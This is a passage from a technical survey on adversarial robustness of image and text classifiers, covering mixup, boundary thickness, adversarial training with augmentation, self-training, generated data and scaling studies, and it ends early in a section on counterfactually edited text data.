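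The drop of 4.4 points is well established, since it is the average of three runs that differed by about one point. The explanation has less support, because Terven and colleagues did only one run in which the method picked the rival class at random. In that run, accuracy on the rarest classes was 26.1%, slightly better than with no synthetic points. They also changed only the last layer and placed their points in feature space, so the result may not carry over to generated images that train a whole network. They conclude that boundary points should take account of how common the neighbouring classes are, which neither LiBaGS's importance score nor the boundary GAN's penalty does.

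## Mixing examples of different classes

A fixed rule can also supply the label of a point between classes. Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced in *mixup*, averages two training examples and averages their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

If a pixel value is 0.8 in a cat picture and 0.3 in a truck picture, blending them with $\lambda = 0.7$ gives a value of 0.65 and a label that is 70% cat and 30% truck. Mixup draws $\lambda$ at random from a Beta($a$, $a$) distribution. With $a = 1$, every proportion is equally likely. With a smaller $a$, most blends are close to one of the originals. Mixup also pairs images at random, so about nine in ten pairs on CIFAR-10 combine different classes.

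### Predictions between classes

With the class 1 point at 0.2 and the class 0 point at −0.1, ordinary training keeps increasing $w$, so the probability of class 1 approaches a sudden jump from 0 to 1 somewhere between them. Mixup trains on blends of the two points, whose labels rise in a straight line from 0 at −0.1 to 1 at 0.2. A logistic curve can't be straight, but it fits these labels best when $w$ is about 17 and the boundary is at 0.05, the midpoint. Mixup therefore centres the boundary between the points and makes the probability change gradually.

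With a common 18-layer network, mixup raised clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.4% to 78.9% on CIFAR-100. Most of the CIFAR-10 gain depended on mixing the labels as well as the images. When Zhang and colleagues blended the images but gave each blend the label of the nearer image, accuracy was only 94.8%.

Mixup's straight-line labels are not always the right target. In an example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), three quarters of the inputs at 1 and one quarter of the inputs at −1 are positive. Ordinary logistic regression learns exactly these probabilities. Mixup doesn't, because the logistic curve that best fits the line between the two points is slightly too flat to match the probabilities at those points. A blend can also land on a real example of another class. *GenLabel* (2022) describes a point of one class midway between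 two points of another. Blending the outer two can create an example at the middle point with their label, which pulls the boundary towards that point.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure of how gradual the change between classes is. Take a training image $x_r$ that the network puts in class $i$, and an adversarial version $x_s$ that it puts in class $j$. Write $g_{ij}(x)$ for the probability of class $i$ minus that of class $j$, and $x(t) = t x_r + (1-t) x_s$ for the points on the segment between the images. The boundary thickness is

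$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 I\{\alpha < g_{ij}(x(t)) < \beta\}\, dt\,\right]$$

where $I$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For each pair, this is the length of the stretch on which class $i$ leads by more than $\alpha$ but less than $\beta$. The experiments used $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$.

The margin is the special case of thickness where $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ and $x_s$ is the nearest boundary point, so the stretch runs from the image to the boundary. For other settings, the two measures can differ greatly. In the one-dimensional example, thickness is $\ln 7 / w$, or 0.11 for $w = 17$. Multiplying both $w$ and $b$ by ten leaves the boundary at 0.05 and both margins at 0.15, but reduces the thickness to 0.011.

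Yang and colleagues proved that mixup's ideal solution has the thickest possible boundary in a worst-case sense. If we divide the range of $g_{ij}$ into strips of equal width, a prediction that changes linearly between two examples covers the same distance in every strip, so no strip is especially thin.

Yang and colleagues then compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries, ordinary training with weight decay came next, and training without weight decay gave the thinnest. Accuracy on images with noise, blur or simulated weather followed the same order. In adversarial training, they varied the learning rate, weight penalties, early stopping and the erasure of image patches. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust test accuracy and a smaller gap between robust training and test accuracy. The average margin did not separate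 the better networks from the worse ones, although they could only approximate it along the direction of an attack.

These are correlations, and thickness can't be the whole cause, because rescaling a network's scores changes thickness without affecting true robust accuracy. Thickness probably works as an indicator because the training choices that reduce overfitting also make the network's scores change less abruptly.

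Noisy mixup is meant to thicken the boundary further. With some probability, it replaces one of the two images with pure noise, labelled as an extra class called "NONE". The table gives the reported accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18. The transferred examples come from an attack on a different network.

| Data set | Method | Clean | Corrupted images | Transferred, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps, 4/255 |
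|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 96.0 | 78.5 | 46.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy mixup | 94.4 | 83.6 | 78.0 | 11.7 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 78.3 | 51.3 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noisy mixup | 72.2 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 1.5 | 6.7 |

Noisy mixup clearly helps with corrupted images on CIFAR-10 and with transferred examples on both data sets. Its accuracy against PGD at the usual budget is still far below that of adversarial training, which reaches 40% to 50% on CIFAR-10 with networks of this size.

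### Why blends don't stop a strong attack

Mixup alone helps against weak attacks. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that it raised accuracy over ordinary training from 9.3% to 24.8% under a single-step attack, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% under a ten-step attack.

One reason is that blending covers only the directions from one example towards others, while an attacker may use any direction. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which introduced a variant that blends a network's internal features, points this out. Another reason is that nearly all blends lie outside the region that an attacker can reach. If two images differ by 0.8 at some pixel value, a blend stays within 8/255 of the first only if the second makes up less than 4% of it.

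There is a theorem in mixup's favour, but it promises little. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, proved that the mixup loss is approximately an upper bound on the loss under attack, provided the classifier already gets the training points right. For logistic regression without a constant term, the bound covers attacks on $x_i$ of straight-line length at most

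$$|\cos(\theta, x_i)| \; \|x_i\| \; \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$$

The product of the first two factors is the distance from $x_i$ to the boundary. The last factor is an average over a modified distribution of $\lambda$, and it equals 1/3 when mixup draws all proportions equally often. The bound then covers attacks of at most a third of that distance, which are too small to change the point's class. The paper concludes only that mixup helps against small attacks, which tend to be single-step.

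Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that training on blended examples made networks more vulnerable to PGD. They also measured how often a network gives random neighbours of an image the same prediction as the image itself. Of the kinds of augmentation they compared, mixup gave the most consistent predictions around training images and the least consistent around test images. This suggests that the smoothness networks learn from mixup doesn't carry over well to new images.

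*Mixup Inference* (2019) blends inputs when the network is in use and reported better robustness, even against an attack adapted to the defence. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) reported that a later attack reduced that robustness to the level of plain adversarial training.

### Interpolated adversarial training

Since adversarial examples cover the nearby directions that blends miss, one can train on both. Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, process each batch as follows:

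1. Blend the clean images with mixup and compute the loss.
2. Run PGD on the unblended images, using their original labels.
3. Blend the resulting adversarial examples with mixup and compute the loss.
4. Average the two losses and update the network.

The table gives their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with errors converted to percentage accuracies. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and the adversarial-training baseline also trains on both clean and perturbed images.

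| Training | Clean | Single-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.57 | 43.08 | 0.00 |
| Mixup | 96.75 | 67.37 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial | 87.68 | 58.13 | 45.13 |
| Interpolated adversarial | 93.55 | 66.17 | 45.11 |

Interpolated adversarial training recovers about three quarters of the lost clean accuracy without lowering accuracy under PGD. Results in other settings are less favourable. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 46.5% to 41.6%. The variant that blends internal features avoided that fall. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, the method was 3 points better than adversarial training at a budget of 2/255 and 4 points worse at 10/255. It seems to protect more images than adversarial training does against small perturbations, but fewer against large ones.

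Lamb and colleagues suggest that the blends act as extra training data, which fits the view that adversarial training loses accuracy because it has too little data. They also think that blending makes a network discard irrelevant detail. To test this, they trained a small network to predict random labels for 10,000 images from a trained network's features. It predicted the labels of 97% of the images when the features came from an adversarially trained network, but only 71% when they came from a network trained with the internal-blending variant of their method.

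Their tests predate AutoAttack, so the 45.1% may be too high. Bunk and colleagues later ran AutoAttack on networks trained only on blended adversarial examples, with no clean blends. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 82.5% and robust accuracy 46.6%, both slightly below the 83.3% and 47.3% of plain adversarial training. If this comparison carries over to the earlier tests, the gain in clean accuracy there comes mainly from the clean blends. Blending first and then attacking the blend gave 78.5% clean and 47.1% robust accuracy.

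Bunk and colleagues went on to perturb both source images and adjust $\lambda$ together, so as to find the worst blend. The method gained 3.9 points over adversarial training under 20-step PGD but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and it lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy. (The interpolation term in RAAT, from Wang and colleagues, blends two versions of the same image and so never mixes classes.)

### Ordinary augmentation, reconsidered

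Several kinds of augmentation, including Mixup, had given disappointing results in adversarial training. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) cites the conclusion that nothing beyond padding and cropping an image improves robustness, but it found that augmentation helps when combined with averaging the network's weights over the course of training. In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, Li and Spratling (2023) showed that augmentation can work without such additions. They attribute the earlier failures to the hardness and diversity of the augmentation.

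An augmentation's hardness is how much it lowers the robust accuracy of a network trained without it. Li and Spratling applied 12 transformations, including rotation, shearing and changes of contrast, at up to seven levels of hardness. Harder augmentation steadily reduced robust overfitting. Up to a point it also raised robust accuracy, though it usually lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Beyond that point both accuracies fell, because the network could no longer fit the altered images. Small networks reach this limit at lower hardness. AutoAugment, a set of transformations selected by an automated search for ordinary training, lowered a narrow network's clean accuracy by 4 points and its robust accuracy by 2.5.

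Diversity is how much the alterations vary while their average hardness stays the same. Li and Spratling drew each image's transformation from a pool, and both clean and robust accuracy rose when they enlarged the pool from one transformation to ten. Erasing or cropping a different area each time, instead of a fixed one, also raised both.

Their own scheme, IDBH, flips an image, crops it and shifts the cropped part to a random place, changes its colour or shape, and erases a random patch. The label stays the same. They searched for the strengths and probabilities that gave the highest robustness. The table compares the schemes' results, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Cutout erases a square, and Cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels.

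| Augmentation | Clean, best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip and crop | 82.50 | 48.21 | 42.46 |
| Cutout | 83.35 | 49.18 | 47.75 |
| Cutmix | 82.47 | 49.73 | 48.09 |
| AutoAugment | 83.41 | 49.15 | 48.71 |
| IDBH | 83.96 | 50.74 | 49.99 |

IDBH's robust accuracy at its last epoch is 1.8 points higher than the baseline's at its best epoch, so IDBH does more than replace early stopping. Li and Spratling picked the best epoch using test images, which slightly inflates the scores in every row. A larger network also improved, from 85.9% to 88.6% clean accuracy and from 53.4% to 55.8% robust accuracy, and on SVHN robust accuracy rose by 7 points.

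IDBH alters images without using the decision boundary. PGD then finds an adversarial example near each altered image, so the network trains on adversarial examples from many more parts of the input space. This partly makes up for a shortage of data and takes little compute.

Later work supports the finding about diversity. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) found that no single transformation gave a substantial gain on a version of CIFAR-10 with rare classes, but robustness rose as the pool of transformations grew. Three transformations that were harmful on their own helped as part of the pool. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) reports the same pattern for images with many colour bands, where only rotation helped by itself, and only slightly.

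*AROID* (2023) trains a second network to choose the transformations for each image as training proceeds, and reports higher robustness than IDBH with less computation. Combining augmentation with adversarial training doesn't always improve both clean accuracy and robustness. AugMix blends several altered versions of one image and trains the model to make consistent predictions for them. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) finds that combining AugMix with adversarial training keeps clean accuracy high but loses some robustness to attacks.

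## Anchoring the boundary with unlabelled and generated data

Transformations and blends rework the same 50,000 photographs. Robust self-training adds inputs that are not in the labelled training set, and nobody has to label them by hand. Three research groups proposed it in 2019 to raise robust accuracy, and Raghunathan and colleagues then studied its effect on clean accuracy. It has three steps:

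1. Train a standard model on the labelled images.
2. Run that model on a large set of unlabelled inputs and store its predictions as labels, known as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with an ordinary loss on the clean inputs and a robust loss on their perturbed copies.

The standard model's boundary lies too close to the data, but nearly every clean input is on the correct side of it. Training the new model to match the standard model's predictions at hundreds of thousands of points anchors the new boundary, while the robust loss pushes that boundary away from the same points.

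### Why the anchor protects clean accuracy

In linear regression without noise, the anchor removes the cost to clean accuracy entirely. Raghunathan and colleagues consider all models that fit the labelled data exactly and give an input the same prediction as every permitted perturbation of it. Among these, robust self-training picks the one that agrees most closely with the standard model on unlabelled inputs. They proved that

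$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) \leq L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) \qquad L_{\text{rob}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) = L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})$$

where $\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}$ is the self-trained solution, $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ is the standard model, $L_{\text{std}}$ is the standard error and $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the error under attack. Its clean error is no higher than the standard model's, and an attack does not raise its error at all.

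The unlabelled inputs matter because they determine what "closely" means. The average squared disagreement between two linear models is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x \cdot \theta - x \cdot \hat\theta_{\text{std}})^2\big] = (\theta - \hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top \Sigma\, (\theta - \hat\theta_{\text{std}})$$

so a difference in some direction counts in proportion to how much natural inputs vary in that direction. The standard error uses the same weights.

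In the earlier three-dimensional example, the added point moved the first two parameters from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.6) and raised the standard error from 1.40 to 1.76. Robust self-training keeps the same constraint but gives the second direction ten times the weight, so it minimizes

$$\theta_1^2 + 10\,\theta_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1.2$$

The answer is about (1.09, 0.11), close to the true values of (1, 0.2), and the standard error falls to about 0.09.

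The pseudo-labels in this example are poor, since the standard solution predicts zero for any input that varies only in the first two directions. They still help because the true parameters also satisfy the constraint. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared weighted distance from the standard solution to the true parameters (1.40) is the sum of the squared weighted distances from the standard solution to the new one (1.31) and from the new one to the true parameters (0.09). The new error therefore cannot exceed the old one.

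The argument fails if the true function violates the constraints, as it would if a perturbation changed the correct answer. The theorem also assumes enough unlabelled inputs to know $\Sigma$ exactly.

### Half a million unlabelled images

For CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues had taken from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. The table gives their results, in per cent, for a WRN-28-10 with a budget of 8/255.

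| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | None | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The robust accuracies are too high because they were measured with 20-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) trained the same kind of network with TRADES and 500,000 Tiny Images. Its robust accuracy was 62.5% under PGD and 58.6% under AutoAttack, so the last row is probably about four points too high.

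Self-training recovered more than half, but not all, of the clean accuracy that adversarial training had lost. Under the theorem, it would have recovered all of it in linear regression. The extra images also improved ordinary training.

One earlier method used the same unlabelled images but trained the model only to make consistent predictions under perturbation, without pseudo-labels. It reached 56.5% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 83.2%, lower than that of adversarial training with no extra images. The unlabelled images seem to protect clean accuracy only when the new model is also trained to match the standard model's predictions on them.

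The anchor doesn't appear to limit models that are already more accurate than the standard one. When the attacker could rotate and shift images instead of changing pixel values, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Self-training raised it further, to 95.8%, and raised robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%. With pixel perturbations, self-training improved clean accuracy over adversarial training by about three times as much for small labelled sets as for large ones.

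### Training images from a generator

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures, and many tasks never had such a collection. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the collected images with generated ones. They trained a generator on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images alone, labelled its output with a standard classifier, and trained a robust network on both real and generated images. Their best network reached 66.1% robust accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier network trained without extra data and 65.9% for the best trained with extra real images.

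This is surprising, because the generator was trained only on photographs that the classifier was also trained on. It adds its own way of interpolating between them. Gowal and colleagues suggest that extra images help if they are diverse and complement the training set, whereas ordinary augmentation produces images close to the originals. To test this, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the pixel values of each class and sampled 100,000 images per class. These images were extremely blurry, yet adding them raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points when real images made up 80% of each batch. When real images made up less than half, robust accuracy was lower than with real images alone.

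*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* gives three conditions that together are sufficient for generated data to help:

- The standard classifier that supplies the labels is accurate enough.
- The generator rarely produces an image that is adversarial to that classifier.
- The generator produces realistic images often enough.

Gowal and colleagues show that the last two are enough only for a network of unlimited capacity. A network of limited capacity also needs generated images that follow the real distribution.

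The second condition is a reason for caution when generating points near the boundary. An image just beyond a standard model's boundary may still show the original class, so the model would give it the wrong pseudo-label. Training the robust network on that image would then help keep the boundary where the standard model put it, when the goal is to move it.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, avoided pseudo-labels by using a diffusion model that generates images of a requested class, which then serves as the label. To build a set of one million images, they generated five million, scored them with a standard classifier and kept the top-scoring fifth of each class. This is nearly the opposite of targeting the boundary, because the highest-scoring images are probably the easiest for the classifier to label.

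The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent for one large architecture, WRN-70-16, under AutoAttack at 8/255. An epoch here means 50,000 training images from either source.

| Source | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier best without generated data | None | 200 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | 1 million | 800 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
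| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74 | 66.11 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

From the first row to the last, clean accuracy rose by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.6. That supports the view that a shortage of data causes much of the usual loss of clean accuracy. Training also became ten times as long, so the generated images don't account for the whole gain, although longer training would have helped little without them. Wang and colleagues report that their generated data eliminated robust overfitting.

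With the smaller WRN-28-10, training on one million of the newer images for 400 epochs gave 63.35% robust accuracy, while Gowal and colleagues had needed 100 million images and 2,000 epochs to reach 63.38%. Better images may explain the difference, but the labels and the way images were selected had also changed.

### How far scale can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on network size, the number of images and their quality. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images from seven generator settings. One of the formulas they fitted to the test loss is

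$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, and $E'$ remains. Both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the features of generated and real images. A lower FID means that the two are more alike.

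The fit implied that the best earlier network, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, was too large for its training set. With about the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network (79 million parameters instead of 267 million) on more images and reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point higher. Their largest network reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. Its training used 500 million samples, including 300 million different generated images, and took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The ten-step attack makes each step of adversarial training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

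Scaling further looks unpromising. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be far off, but even with a large error, matching human performance this way would be impractical.

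They suspected that the attack itself causes the ceiling. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best network. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

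For at least 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, a perturbation within the usual budget seems able to move the image across the true border between classes. The real share may be higher, because nobody checked the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly. The attacked images that were checked are better evidence of such crossings than the blends of Kienitz and colleagues, because they are adversarial examples and people judged them. However, the test was small and the judges were not independent of the study.

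The best network's robust accuracy is 79.5% when the invalid images are excluded. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images. These images keep their original labels, so generating more data and attacking it the same way would also produce more wrong labels.

It is less clear how much image quality matters. The scaling fits favour a low FID, but the bell-curve images helped despite being smears. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, gave generated images the textures of paintings. This made their FID much worse but still improved accuracy on images with noise, blur or similar damage. They didn't test robustness to attacks. Plausibly, FID ranks the output of similar generators well but misses some of what makes an image useful for training.

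### The position in 2026

According to Siedel and colleagues, all the top models for adversarial robustness on RobustBench use generated data. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the VanillaBench comparison has 75.3% robust accuracy.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, February 2026) reports 95.1% clean accuracy and 72.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a vision transformer trained on 50 million generated images. The network is 1.5 points more accurate on clean images than the largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues, but 1.7 points less robust. Its clean accuracy equals that of the ordinary WRN-28-10 from 2020 and is below that of the best ordinary models.

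Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model both to generate the images and to guide the classifier's internal features. For each training image, the frozen diffusion model computes features from a slightly noisy copy. An extra loss term then pushes the classifier's features for the adversarial example, after a learned conversion, to point in the same direction as the diffusion model's features. For the vision transformer, this raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 0.7.

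The guidance helped more without generated images, raising a WRN-34-10's clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and its robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. Part of the benefit of generated images therefore seems to come from what the diffusion model has learned about how images vary, which a classifier can also learn through its features. Generated images still improved robustness much more than the guidance did.

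On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, their most robust network reached 76.3% clean and 56.4% robust accuracy. Its training used four million generated images and started from a network that others had pretrained on a large dataset.

Training requires substantial computation for a task with 32-by-32-pixel images. Huang and colleagues report about two minutes per epoch on four H100 processors, so a run of 2,000 epochs takes nearly three days. They estimate that all their experiments took about 6,000 processor-hours. Generating the images requires further computation. The older diffusion model that Ghosh and colleagues used takes 16 days on one A100 processor to make 100 million images.

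### Does targeting still help?

None of these large data sets favours images near the boundary. If such images teach the network more, a well-chosen subset should achieve the same robustness for less. Maroto and Frossard (2024), in *PUMA*, tested this by removing images with large margins and reducing the perturbation on those with small ones. Their method needs a robust network that is already trained, and works as follows:

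1. Estimate the margin $m_i$ of every real and generated training image with DeepFool, using the trained network. Count the margin as negative if that network misclassifies the image.
2. Remove the images with the largest margins.
3. Train a new network on the rest, with a separate budget for each image: $m_i$ itself if it lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits. A negative budget means perturbing the image so that its loss falls.

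The reduced budgets are necessary because removing only easy images increases the share of images whose perturbed copies cross the true border. Maroto and Frossard showed this in a simple model where one linear classifier learns from examples labelled by another. In ordinary training, removing the points with the largest margins made the error fall exponentially with the amount of data, much faster than without removal. This advantage disappeared with strong enough perturbations, but returned when they also removed every point whose margin was smaller than the perturbation.

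The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent for a ResNet-18 trained with one million generated images. Images are classed as "hard" or "easy" by how often an adversarially trained network misclassified them. Robust accuracy is measured against the Carlini–Wagner attack, not AutoAttack.

| Training set and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images, fixed budget | 87.87 | 58.57 |
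| Random 22% removed, fixed budget | 87.64 | 58.27 |
| Hardest 12% removed, fixed budget | 86.05 | 58.40 |
| Easiest 22% removed, fixed budget | 88.87 | 57.40 |
| All images, budget set by margin | 89.91 | 58.18 |
| Largest 20% of margins removed, budget set by margin | 90.65 | 58.42 |

PUMA's best run reached 91.4% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy, a gain of 3.5 points in clean accuracy at the same robustness. In that run, the network that estimated the margins had also trained on the generated images. Most of the gain in the table comes from the budgets, which account for 2.0 of the 2.8 points, while removing images adds only 0.7. Randomly removing more than a fifth of the images made little difference, which shows that much of the data is redundant.

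Lee and colleagues, who used no generated data, found that removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy. Here, removing them helped early in training but was worse than removing images at random by the end. Hard images may be harmful mainly when a network sees the same few repeatedly.

More accurate margins did not improve PUMA. When Maroto and Frossard estimated the margins with a much more robust WRN-70-16, clean accuracy fell to 88.8% and robust accuracy to 54.8%. The method worked best when the network that estimated the margins had the same architecture and training data as the new network. This suggests that the margins are useful more as a guide to what a particular network can fit than as estimates of the distance to the true border.

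PUMA also did worse on larger images. On 100 classes from a bigger version of ImageNet, the separate budgets raised clean accuracy from 38.3% to 43.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 14.6% to 13.1%. Removing 10% of the images then cut robust accuracy to 7.2%. More than 80% of the images had margins below 8/255, so most of them got a reduced budget.

Ghosh and colleagues kept the budget fixed and varied only which extra images they used. In their best method, they group the images by their features in a standard network and favour those almost equally far from the centres of the two nearest groups. The table gives the robust accuracy (%) of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

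| Extra images used | From 500,000 real images | From 1 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Random 20% | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| 20%, chosen by low confidence | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| 20%, chosen by position between groups | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| All, stopped after 100 epochs | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| All, trained to peak robustness | 58.6 | 58.4 |

Selecting images by their position between groups beats selecting them at random by 3.0 to 3.6 points. It beats training on all the images for the same 100 epochs by only 0.2 points for real images and 1.3 for generated ones. For real images, much of the reported saving in training time therefore comes from stopping early, which doesn't require selecting images.

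It is also uncertain whether closeness to the boundary explains the gain. Selecting images by low confidence, the more direct sign that an image lies near the boundary, barely beat random selection. Ghosh and colleagues blame overconfident predictions and noisy outliers. Their methods also mix in images from farther away, and the best mixture of generated data had only 40% of its images near the boundary. A higher share lowered robust accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting.

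Selecting from a generated set also requires generating every image first. Fine-tuning the diffusion model to produce images between groups directly gave 57.4% robust accuracy and cut the total time from 61 hours for the full set to 16 hours.

Maroto and Frossard found that removing large-margin images raised clean accuracy more with one million or ten million generated images than with 200,000. Selection might therefore help more with the 50 million to 300 million images used to train the strongest networks, but neither study tested it at that scale.

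## Text classifiers, biased data and the safety filters of language models

Methods for images rely on small numerical changes to an input, such as raising a pixel value by 8/255. Words can't be changed this way. Researchers can perturb the numbers that a classifier converts words into, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any sentence. They therefore create additional training examples mostly by replacing, inserting or deleting words in existing text.

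The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review doesn't change the verdict, but inserting "not" can reverse it. If an edit preserves the meaning, the edited text keeps the original label, like an adversarial copy, and training on it pushes the boundary away. If an edit reverses the meaning, the edited text gets the other label, and training on it draws the boundary in between the two versions. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe the first kind of training as a remedy for classifiers that are too sensitive to changes and the second as a remedy for classifiers that are not sensitive enough.

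### Edits that flip the true label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite texts so that a different label applied. The workers had to keep each text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One film review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8.

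The aim is to break accidental correlations. Suppose the word "horror" appears in 30 negative reviews and 10 positive ones. A classifier can gain accuracy by treating the word as a sign of a negative review. Workers who edit all 40 reviews to reverse their verdicts have no reason to change the genre. The original and edited reviews together then include 40 negative and 40 positive reviews containing "horror", so the word no longer predicts the verdict. Kaushik and colleagues found that "horror" and "romantic" were among the most influential words when a linear classifier trained on the original or the edited reviews alone, but not when it trained on both.

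The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of classifiers trained on 3,400 film reviews, either all original or half original and half edited. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network for text, and BERT is a language model already trained on a large body of text.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
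| Support vector machine | Half edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| LSTM | Original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| LSTM | Half edited | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |
| BERT | Original | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT | Half edited | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

Replacing half of the original reviews with edited ones lowered the accuracy of the support vector machine and BERT on original reviews by less than two points. The large gains on edited reviews are weaker evidence of robustness than the gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, whose texts no worker had edited. The same pool of workers wrote the edited training and test reviews and probably had the same habits in both, and BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. When Kaushik and colleagues added 1,700 edited reviews to 19,000 originals, BERT's accuracy on original reviews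 stayed at 93.2% and its accuracy on edited ones rose from 88.3% to 93.9%.

They also edited data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Students are indoors" follows from "Students are inside of a lecture hall". A worker replaced "Students are indoors" with "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the other sentence. The loss of accuracy on original data was larger for this task. With 8,300 training pairs, including edited pairs lowered BERT's accuracy on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5% and raised its accuracy on edited pairs from 55.4% to 67.1%.

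### Why replications found less

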